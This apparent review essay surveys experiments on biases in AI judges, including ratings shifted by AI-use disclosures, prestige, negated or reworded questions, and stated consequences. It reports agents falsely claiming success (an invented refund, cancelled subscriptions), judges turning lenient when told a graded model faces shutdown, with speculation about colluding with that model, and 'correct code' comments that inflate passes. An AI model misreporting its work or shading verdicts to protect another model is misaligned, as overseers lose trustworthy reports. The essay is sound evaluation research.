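Reviewers can also learn about the author's identity from the statement on AI use that ICLR now requires. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, changed only this statement in 150 papers and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Stating that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not change ratings significantly. The table shows the changes for two stronger statements, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Five of the reviewers gave a rating either directly or after writing a review.

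| Reviewer | AI agent ran the experiments: direct rating | After a review | AI did all the work: direct rating | After a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

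All the drops for "AI did all the work" are statistically significant, but the drops for the AI agent are significant only for Sonnet and Argon. In nine of the ten comparisons, the drop was smaller when the model wrote a review first, with the largest difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash. This pattern appears in the averages, and Leysen and colleagues did not test it. The statement that AI did all the work was also the only statement of AI use in which the authors did not take responsibility for the content, so AI use may not explain the whole drop.

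The sixth reviewer, Jev, returns a probability for each possible rating. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, and changed the statement on one accepted paper at a time. When they used Jev's most likely rating, the statement about an AI agent raised the rejection rate among accepted papers by 13 percentage points compared with a repeat review alone. When they used Jev's average rating, weighted by probability, it raised the rate by 77 points. The average fell slightly for almost every paper, and many accepted papers were just above the cutoff, so a small bias can change many more decisions when the score is finer.

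### When the author's identity is evidence

A reviewer can learn something about a paper from its authors' reputation. Zhao and colleagues also analyzed human ratings of more than 18,000 ICLR papers. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions, even for papers with no public preprint to reveal who wrote them. The rise was about 0.05 points per tier on a ten-tier prestige scale, or nearly half a point from bottom to top. Some reviewers may have guessed who the authors were, but better-known institutions probably do submit better papers on average.

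The effect on the AI reviewers was of similar size, but that doesn't show they used reputation sensibly, because they had also read some of the paper. Reputation should count only for what the text leaves uncertain, so its effect should shrink as the reviewer reads more. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the average score difference between the famous and obscure authors was 0.39 points when the models saw only the abstract, 0.32 when they also saw the introduction, and still 0.32 when they saw the full main text. We would expect a clearer decline if the models had been using reputation to fill gaps in their knowledge.

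Howell and colleagues argue correctly that prestige carried no information in their experiment because the manuscripts were identical, but GPT-4o-mini had no way of knowing that the researchers had assigned the authors at random. An author's record matters more when the judge can't check the work. It is relevant to whether the data are genuine, for example, which the text can't show, but it adds almost nothing to the verdict on a mathematical proof that the judge can verify line by line.

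Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who doubts experiments run by AI should examine the data and code instead of lowering the rating. This is good advice when the data and code are available, but their AI reviewers had only the paper, so they could act on reasonable doubt only by lowering the rating. They might still have misjudged how much doubt was reasonable, which the experiment doesn't test.

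Even when a reviewer uses the authors' reputation accurately, an editor who knows the authors may count it twice, once through the review and once in their own judgment. An experiment could combine blind ratings with the authors' records, compare the result with ratings from AI reviewers who saw the real authors, and check which better predicts whether a paper's results hold up.

Leniency is least justified when a model judges its own work. A model that knows it wrote a patch has, if anything, a reason to be more careful, because it may overlook the same mistakes it made when writing it.

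## Controlled experiments that change the question or the stated consequences

Other researchers have kept the submission and its metadata the same and changed the judge's instructions, either by asking the question differently or by stating the consequences of the verdict.

### Asking whether a text is toxic or non-toxic

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges opposite questions about the same items. In one version of the toxicity task, the judge had to say whether a text was toxic, and in the other, whether it was non-toxic. The other three tasks were to decide whether an answer was truthful, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave concrete help toward a prohibited goal. The last task had 300 items and the others had 1,000 each.

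A consistent judge answers "yes" to one question and "no" to its opposite. Hwang and colleagues define inconsistency as the share of items that get the same answer to both. They measure acquiescence, a tendency to say "yes" whatever the question, as the share of "yes" answers across both versions minus 50%. This equals half the difference between the share of items with two yeses and the share with two noes. A judge that gives two yeses to 10% of items and two noes to another 10% therefore has an inconsistency of 20% and an acquiescence of zero.

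| Judge | Inconsistency, average of four tasks | Acquiescence, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |

Random guessing would give an inconsistency of 50%. A judge that overlooked the word "not" would contradict itself every time by giving the same answer to both questions, so rates above 50% suggest that the smallest models often misread the negation, which is a lack of ability more than a bias. Larger models are not always more consistent. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9% of the toxicity items, while the 7B version did so on only 5.7%.

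All four Llama models leaned toward "yes", all four OpenAI models leaned toward "no", and the Qwen models were mixed. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested similar questions on legal texts, such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the models in the 2025 study leaned toward "no" in English, whereas people tend to lean toward "yes".

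Even a small bias toward "yes" or "no" can affect measured alignment. A judge that leans toward "no" passes too many responses when a safety test asks whether a response was harmful, and too few when the test asks whether the response avoided harm. The two pass rates differ by the share of items where the judge answers "no" to both questions minus the share where it answers "yes" to both. GPT-5 gave contradictory answers on 10.7% of the items about prohibited goals, so its two pass rates on those items could differ by at most 10.7 points.

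One of GPT-5's contradictions concerned a response to a request for a video game that glorifies violence against civilians. GPT-5 said yes when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, saying that it outlined specific design elements. It also said yes when asked whether the response avoided such guidance, saying that the description was generic and had no concrete steps.

Chance explains little of this, at least for GPT-5-mini, whose verdicts varied on 0.8% of items over three runs with identical prompts. Hwang and colleagues did not repeat runs for the other judges. But some double noes may be more defensible than they look. The judges had no way to answer "unclear", and a reader who wants clear evidence before saying "yes" might answer "no" to both questions about an ambiguous comment.

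Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that negation is also narrower than the framing effect in psychology. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the wording changed people's willingness to take a risk. A question about toxicity involves no risky choice, and contradictory answers to it can't both be right. We therefore can't infer from the experiment whether a judge would be more lenient toward a system described as "95% safe" than toward one described as "5% unsafe".

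*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) instead varied whether the question named a possible answer. Nine open models answered multiple-choice questions on law, finance and medicine. They were right 55% to 62% of the time when the question was neutral and 70% to 90% when it named the correct option. When it named a wrong option, seven of the nine did worse than on the neutral question. The models were answering questions rather than grading, and they had to answer without reasoning first. But "Is this response unsafe?" also names a possible verdict, so it may bias judges toward that verdict.

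### Rewording without negation

Hwang and colleagues did not include a plain rewording for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the inconsistency comes from negation. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on pairs of instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Like Lukassen and colleagues, they subtracted the changes that occur by chance when a prompt is repeated.

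Rewording lowered agreement by a further 5.7 percentage points when judges assessed factual statements, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. The drop was 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Any change of rating on that scale counts as a disagreement, even from 3 to 4, but coherence was still the least stable task when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scale to two categories.

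The factual statements came from TruthfulQA, as did the truthfulness task in the negation experiment, where GPT-5 contradicted itself on 5.6% of items and GPT-5-mini on 6.1%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and prompts, but negating a question may disrupt strong judges hardly more than any other change of wording.

Newer judges are more consistent on factual statements, but not always on ratings such as coherence. With rewording, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 3.0 points on factual statements and 18.0 on coherence, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6 and 6.2.

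These experiments are easy to get wrong. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* contained a prompt that reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

#### The effect on a safety benchmark

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how rewording the judge's prompt changes a published safety metric. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, using 12 prompts that defined harm the same way. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Prompts that differed only in surface wording produced gaps of up to 20.1 points. The wording could also change which model looked safer. GLM-5 had more harmful responses than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and fewer under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

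These gaps are between the highest and lowest rates across several prompts, so two prompts chosen at random would usually differ by less. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful depends a good deal on the threshold used, and a small change in the instructions may be enough to shift that threshold.

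The answer scale also affects scores. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that the same item received an average score for the presence of sexism of 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 3.17 on a scale from A to E.

Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt gave the most accurate rate, and no one checked that the prompts set the same standard. One of the three wordings tended to give the highest rates for the models with the largest swings, and the judge may have read it as stricter. If so, the judge was following its instructions, and the mistake was to treat the prompts as equivalent.

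### A new standard or the old one in new words

A judge should change its verdict when the standard changes, but not when only the wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both requirements with records of AI agents' actions and a written safety policy. Some of their rewrites kept the policy's meaning, for example by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" or by moving the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved six properties of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it allowed. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy that prohibited "any violation" with a lenient one concerned with "clear and significant violations".

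| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient policy | Verdicts changed by equivalent rewrites, beyond chance | Disagreement between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, all but one went from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy's content. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the judge most affected by rewording, changed more than four times as many verdicts when the standard changed as when only the wording did. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to real changes and to mere rewording "with comparable strength".

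Rewrites that kept the meaning the same had a smaller but harmful effect. Moving the exceptions to the front, without changing them, altered 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond chance and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The effect of equivalent rewrites persisted when Weng and colleagues looked only at clear cases, so ambiguity doesn't explain it.

The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no effect of rewording beyond its own random variation. It seems to be noisy, which repeated runs can average out, and not swayed by wording. Weng and colleagues rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. But random changes would produce about the same share, 30%, because half the cases from the relevant benchmark in their main sample were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent.

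A judge can change its verdicts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 70.5% of its verdicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32.0%. ASSEBench, one of the benchmarks in the study, has human labels for both a strict and a lenient standard. Comparing each verdict with the label for the matching standard would show whether DeepSeek-V3.2 relaxed too much or Claude Haiku 4.5 too little.

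Telling a judge to be strict can correct one that is too lenient, but it can also make a well-calibrated one less accurate. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), 17 open-weight models graded two computer-science exams with and without a sentence that made the grader strict. On a machine learning exam, where 15 of the models had been giving too many marks, the sentence made seven of them more accurate. It helped none of the models on the other exam.

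### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

Gupta and colleagues kept the question and the standard the same and added only a note about retraining, shutdown or deployment. Their fixed responses included safe answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers and borderline ones, such as a description of dangerous chemical mixtures without a proper warning. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

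The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks was in R1's verdicts on borderline HarmBench responses. R1 labeled 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the note mentioned deployment.

Typical shifts were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each judge and consequence across the safety benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard. The drops in their detailed results are smaller, ranging from 0.3 to 2.6 points when averaged over both benchmarks, with an overall mean of 1.6.

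To show that leniency was systematic, Gupta and colleagues divided the results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, type of response and consequence. They report that 58 cells showed leniency. That count includes cells with no change at all, and the detailed results give slightly different numbers:

| Benchmark | Cells with fewer unsafe verdicts | No change | More unsafe verdicts | Average change |
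|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

The cells aren't independent, because the three consequences share the same responses and the same neutral verdicts. This weakens the evidence from the 46 drops and 16 rises, a split that would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the cells were independent. For example, DeepSeek-V3 labeled one of 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe under the neutral prompt and none under the other three, so a single verdict produced three of the lenient cells. R1's verdicts also vary by chance, so if its one neutral run happened to be strict, all three comparisons would look lenient.

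The pattern also depends on the benchmark. Unsafe verdicts fell consistently on HarmBench, but most of the drops on WildGuard came from DeepSeek-V3 alone. The count leaves out MT-Bench, a set of general questions, where unsafe verdicts fell in 13 cells and rose in 14. R1's results on MT-Bench cover only 9 to 13 of the 80 responses in each cell, although the paper describes its coverage as complete.

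Gupta and colleagues also tested five of the largest shifts individually and report that all were significant. This is better evidence than the count of cells, but choosing the largest shifts makes a chance result more likely to appear significant. Running the neutral prompt several times and resampling whole responses would give a more reliable estimate. For now, there is fair evidence that these notes made the three judges slightly more lenient on HarmBench, but little that they do so in general.

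More lenient verdicts were sometimes more accurate. Under the neutral prompt, Qwen wrongly labeled 10.0% of the safe HarmBench answers unsafe, and each of the three notes reduced this to 7.3%. But on overtly harmful responses, Qwen's false pass rate rose from 4% to 8% when the note mentioned shutdown or deployment, though this is only six more responses out of 150.

#### Whether the stakes caused the shift

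Besides stating a consequence, each note began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the evaluation, for example as "a critical safety audit", whereas the neutral prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. The judges may have been responding to the official tone or to the word "safety".

The deployment note made judges more lenient on average, although Gupta and colleagues had expected it to make them stricter, since passing a dangerous model would then do more harm. They suggest that judges avoid conflict whenever the stakes are high. A judge inclined to help the model it grades would also be lenient in all three conditions, because a good score prevents that model's retraining or shutdown and gets it deployed. It is also possible that the stated consequences caused little of the leniency.

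Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to a safety policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee. This changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, so administrative text doesn't always make a judge lenient. The comparison with Gupta and colleagues' experiment is only partial, because the details were in the policy and the judges were different. A direct control would keep Gupta and colleagues' description of the evaluation and drop the sentence about what happens to the model. It would also be worth running on stronger judges, since the original three are well behind the best models of late 2026.

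### Whether a judge's reasons reveal the bias

Gupta and colleagues report that none of R1's 4,560 reasoning texts under the three notes mentioned the stakes. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't detect this bias. A reader could discount a verdict if the judge wrote, for example, "I should be careful, because this model might be shut down".

That conclusion rests on a keyword search. The keywords included "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "my verdict will", so the search would have missed a remark such as "this model could be taken offline". They also included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should sometimes appear in reasoning about thousands of responses to harmful requests, as in "drug production" or "legal consequences". The search found no matches, which suggests that it may not have worked properly. Someone should test it on texts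 known to contain the keywords before relying on that result.

Most of R1's verdicts also didn't change, so in most cases there was no influence for its reasoning to mention. Gupta and colleagues don't separately report the cases where the verdict changed with the note, which are the informative ones.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found more varied results when they put labels on the submissions. Six judges chose between two answers and gave a brief reason. In one test, the researchers labeled one answer as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B's choices moved by 32 points, but 57% of its reasons mentioned the dates.

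How often a judge mentions a cue also depends on the task. When labels described the authors as educated or uneducated, Qwen3-235B mentioned this in 76% of its reasons on factual questions but only 13% on creative writing, even though swapping the labels on creative writing moved its choices by 74 points. A mention doesn't prove influence either, since the same judge mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, where that label had almost no effect on its choices.

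The output format required these judges to choose before giving a reason. A reason given afterward can only justify a decision already made, so an omission from it is weaker evidence than an omission from reasoning that comes before the verdict. All six models are also fairly old.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, 2026) proposes a better test than searching for keywords. The researcher changes an irrelevant cue, keeps the texts fixed, and checks whether the judge's explanation changes along with its ranking. This can expose a bias that the judge never mentions, because an explanation based on the texts should stay the same. GPT-5's two explanations about the violent video game fail this test because one calls the response specific and the other calls it generic. Either would look sensible to someone who read it alone.

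## Evidence from agent runs and records that vouch for the work

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the cue and put it in the prompt. Agents also produce cues in ordinary work. A customer-service agent may tell a passenger that a $686 refund has gone to their card when the airline's database contains no such refund. A judge grading the run reads this claim along with the log of what the agent did.

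### Agents that report success after failing

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this "false success" and looks for it in public results from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated requests to an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program compares the final state of the database with the task, so the agent's wording can't affect the result. Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed.

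Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases like "successfully" counted as a claim of completion, and phrases like "I cannot" as an honest failure. The search found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages matched both lists or neither. Human labels for 200 of the runs matched the search results in 91.5% of cases.

False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom can check the system independently, which may explain the lower share, though other differences between the settings may also contribute. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to write out reasons why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

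Five judges then read a sample of runs and reported whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success.

| Judge | Whole run | Last message removed | All the agent's messages removed | Whole run plus task specification |
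|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | not tested |

Guessing gives 0.5, so none of the judges was much use. A checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn made little difference. All five judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

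The runs did contain signs of failure. A simple classifier that Advani trained on word frequencies in the last messages reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Part of its advantage may come from how the runs were selected. A run had to contain a claim of completion to count as a false success, but not to count as a real one. The classifier could therefore improve its score by treating such claims as a warning sign, whereas trusting them would lower a judge's score.

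### Misleading claims and hard cases

Advani concludes that judges mistake confident closing language for evidence of success. The main support comes from comparing two kinds of failure, false successes and honest failures. Across all judges and prompts, the AUROC for telling them apart was between 0.18 and 0.30, which means the judges rated the honest failure as more likely to be a failure in 70% to 82% of pairs.

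Advani describes these scores as "anti-correlated with truth", but both kinds of run failed, so a perfect judge would score them about equally. An agent's admission that it could not do something is also good evidence of failure, so a judge should be more certain that a run containing one failed.

The gap appeared even when the judges saw none of the agent's messages, so something other than those messages must make honest failures easier to recognize, perhaps a tool error or the customer's replies. In the table, removing the closing claim raised the AUROC by less than 0.08 for four judges and lowered it for the fifth, which also suggests that the claim was not the main problem.

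A second benchmark, AppWorld, has no closing messages. Its agents carry out tasks in personal apps, such as email and payments, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever wrote "fail". These agents wrote "success" in 76% of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. Three judges saw the list of the agent's calls to the apps, and their best AUROC was 0.54.

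This result differs from the first because the sample contained only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. The prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score about 0.5. The experiment therefore can't show that judges confuse false success with real success. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.37, so it found false successes more convincing than honest failures. Advani suggests that judges take long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of completion.

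Much of the judges' trouble more likely arises because false successes include many hard cases. Suppose a customer has two similar bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, then reports that it has cancelled the booking. A judge that misses the mix-up will pass the run with or without that message. The search for set phrases would still label the run a false success, because it requires only a failed task and a claim of completion. By contrast, an agent that notices its failure has usually met an obvious obstacle that the judge can also see.

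Judges often pass failed runs because of ordinary mistakes. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents. Of the runs that the most precise of 12 AI judges passed, about 30% were failures. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorts such errors by cause, including cases where the final screen merely resembled the right one and cases where the agent had finished only part of the task or ignored a condition such as "cheapest".

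A paired test can separate the effect of an agent's claim from the effect of task difficulty. In a small test of this kind, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 honest failures as a confident report of success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had contained an explicit admission of failure (24%). Claims do influence judges, but some verdicts may have changed because the rewrite also deleted a truthful admission. Comparing the rewritten runs with versions that have no last message would separate the two effects.

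In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested false claims in agent runs that were otherwise correct. In a simulated support desk, 50 runs ended with an invented sentence, such as a statement that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, had access to the steps, none of which supported the invented sentence, and was told to check each one. It flagged only nine of the 50 runs. These were all eight runs that ended with an apology and a voucher, and one of the 42 that ended with one of the three other invented sentences.

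The judge only had to compare one sentence with six steps, so this wasn't a hard case. It flagged all 200 faults of four other kinds, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and none of 100 correct runs. It seems to have checked the agent's actions carefully but hardly checked what the agent said, though a larger model might check both.

Mohammadi also shows how a judge can appear to detect failures without having the evidence to do so. When the same model was given only the customer's request and the final reply, it still flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in each of those four categories, although the faults had not changed the reply. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Collections of real runs rarely include such matched pairs, so a judge that flags many runs, whether faulty or not, can appear to detect faults.

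Ordinary agent runs can show how often a cue occurs and how it is naturally worded. An experimenter who adds a false claim of success to every run can measure how much the claim shifts the verdict, but not how often agents make such claims when they fail. Estimating how much these claims inflate grades requires both the size of the shift and the frequency of the claims, and that frequency may change if training rewards agents for claiming success.

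### Comments and names in program code

Cues are easier to separate from the quality of the work in programs, because changing comments or variable names doesn't change what a program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They removed the original comments, added one cue at a time and had AI judges decide whether each program was correct. The table shows the percentage of Python programs that two of the judges passed.

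| Cue | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6 | 39.2 | 63.2 | 18.7 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| An extra function that is never used | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |
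| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| Comments misdescribing the program | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |

The comment "correct code" made every judge more lenient. Llama 3.1 70B was more susceptible than either judge in the table, and its false pass rate rose from 16.5% to 41.9%. Comments that misdescribed the program did the most to make judges stricter, lowering GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs by 26.7 percentage points.

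Checking only a judge's accuracy can miss this kind of inflation. In an even mix of correct and incorrect Python programs, the comment "correct code" would raise the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes from 42% to 59%. Its accuracy would also rise, from 72% to 74%, because the judge was failing too many correct programs without the comment.

The comments crediting an expert had little effect on most judges, even though they also promised a correct solution. Perhaps they were less effective than a bare "correct code" because an elaborate guarantee looks more like advertising than a label from someone who has tested the program. The comments crediting a beginner warned of possible errors, so the warning may have lowered pass rates as much as the attribution did.

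Random variable names are a less clean test than comments because they make a program harder to follow. A judge that passes any program in which it finds no fault will then pass more programs, both good and bad. Moon and colleagues suggest instead that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, two random letters were enough to make the judge more lenient, and longer names strengthened the effect. Both explanations are hard to rule out. A comment such as "correct code" avoids the problem because it leaves the code as readable as before.

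Having Gemini write test cases before judging reduced the effect of the cue "correct code" on incorrect programs from 11.7 points to 6.7. But the share of correct programs that Gemini passed without any cue also fell, from 79.7% to 63.8%.

All these judges date from 2024 and early 2025. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a separate audit, tested a GPT-based judge on choosing the better of two sets of software tests. Adding a distraction to the prompt lowered the judge's accuracy from 77% to 63%.

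### Reassurance from a code analyzer

A comment comes from whoever wrote the program, so a judge has reason to doubt it. Notes from an independent tool deserve more trust. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, attached notes from a code analyzer to functions with known security flaws and to repaired versions of the same functions. Some notes on the flawed versions falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and some on the repaired versions falsely stated that a check was missing. A judge could refute either kind of false note by reading the function carefully.

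The false assurances reduced the share of flaws that DeepSeek's chat model found to 64%, from 75% with true notes about the same operations. In a second experiment with seven newer models, the share fell by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of them. False alarms did not cause a similar drop. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions rose from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the check, which it then found.

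The 11-point drop probably overstates how far the assurances misled the model. The true notes pointed out the missing check and seem to have raised the share of flaws it found by about 6 points compared with no notes. Replacing them removed that help as well as adding a false statement. Still, the models checked false reports of problems and tended to accept false assurances, which is the wrong way round for a judge whose job is to catch failures.

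### A record that lists a document as current

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied a record that misleads only by omission. They used RFCs, a series of numbered internet documents, many of which are technical standards. New RFCs often replace older ones, and a public index lists the replacements. The judge assessed an answer that cited one RFC as the current document on a given date. The researchers gave the judge the title, date and abstract of that RFC and of a newer one, but removed any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. The judge therefore generally had to infer the replacement from how closely the two documents matched.

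Shah and colleagues used 48 answers that cited a replaced RFC, and counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason. With a correct line from the record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. For a random half of the errors, they then deleted the replacement from the record, so that it listed the old RFC as "in force". They also included 48 correct answers citing an RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The record correctly listed these RFCs as in force, so flagging one as replaced was a false alarm.

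Each table cell shows the number of errors caught among the 24 with a deleted replacement, followed by the number of false alarms among the 48 updated RFCs.

| What the judge saw besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23, 6 | 23, 8 | 17, 9 | 13, 6 |
| Record: "in force" | 1, 0 | 9, 0 | 9, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6, 0 | 10, 0 | 11, 5 | 0, 0 |
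| "In force", as an unverified note from an automated tagger | 18, 4 | 24, 10 | 17, 9 | 2, 1 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record omits some replacements | 22, 6 | 23, 8 | 17, 7 | 5, 1 |
| "In force", with an option to report a conflict | 0, 0 | 7, 2 | 13, 5 | 0, 0 |

All four judges caught fewer errors with the "in force" line than with the texts alone, and none caught an error that it had missed before. The texts were the same, so the judges were able to spot the errors that they missed only when the line was present. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without comment. Every judge again caught fewer errors with a second random choice of replacements to delete, although half of its cases were the same as in the first.

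The line "no replacement recorded" was literally true but helped very little. A record with no false statements can still mislead a judge if someone forgot to add an entry.

The judges had reason to give the record some weight, since the prompt called the line an "amendment record lookup" and gave no hint of gaps. But a record that omits half of all replacements lists every current document as in force, along with half of the replaced ones, so by Bayes' rule the line should only halve the odds of a replacement. A judge that puts those odds at 9 to 1 after reading the texts should lower them to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Gemini's fall from 23 catches to one would be justified only if the record were almost complete. The judges had no way to determine how many entries were missing, but two documents with the same title and nearly the same abstract were a reason to doubt that the record was complete.

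Lowering the record's standing restored most of the lost catches for three judges. The gains are statistically clear for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude also returned to its original 17 catches, but it had lost only eight, too few for a firm result after correcting for the number of tests. Gemma recovered at most five of its 13.

The false alarms came back too. Some extra false alarms would come with the extra catches even if a judge weighed both the record and the texts. Once it learns that the record has gaps, it should rely less on every "in force", including the correct ones, because it can't tell which they are. Shah and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such a judge would have no reason to flag more of the updated RFCs, and take the increase as a sign that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts. Still, a judge that combined the two sources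 well should do better than it does with the texts alone, and the table shows little sign of that.

The last row shows the results of a test of whether judges had detected a conflict but had no way to report it. When the list of possible findings included a disagreement between the record and the texts, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. The researchers added this test after seeing their main results, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that Gemini had detected the conflicts and followed the record anyway, while the other judges mostly hadn't detected them.

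### The record and the patient's chart

The "in force" line is much like "CHF" (heart failure) on a triage note. Ly and colleagues found that physicians who saw that label tested less often for a blood clot, just as the judges reported fewer replacements when the record listed none.

The evidence from the RFCs is in some ways easier to interpret than that from the triage notes. Differences between cases might explain the triage result, but they can't explain this one, because Shah and colleagues chose the deleted entries at random and kept the texts identical. A physician also has to order a test to find a clot, which takes time and money. The judges already had both documents, so the effort of getting more information can't explain why they missed the errors.

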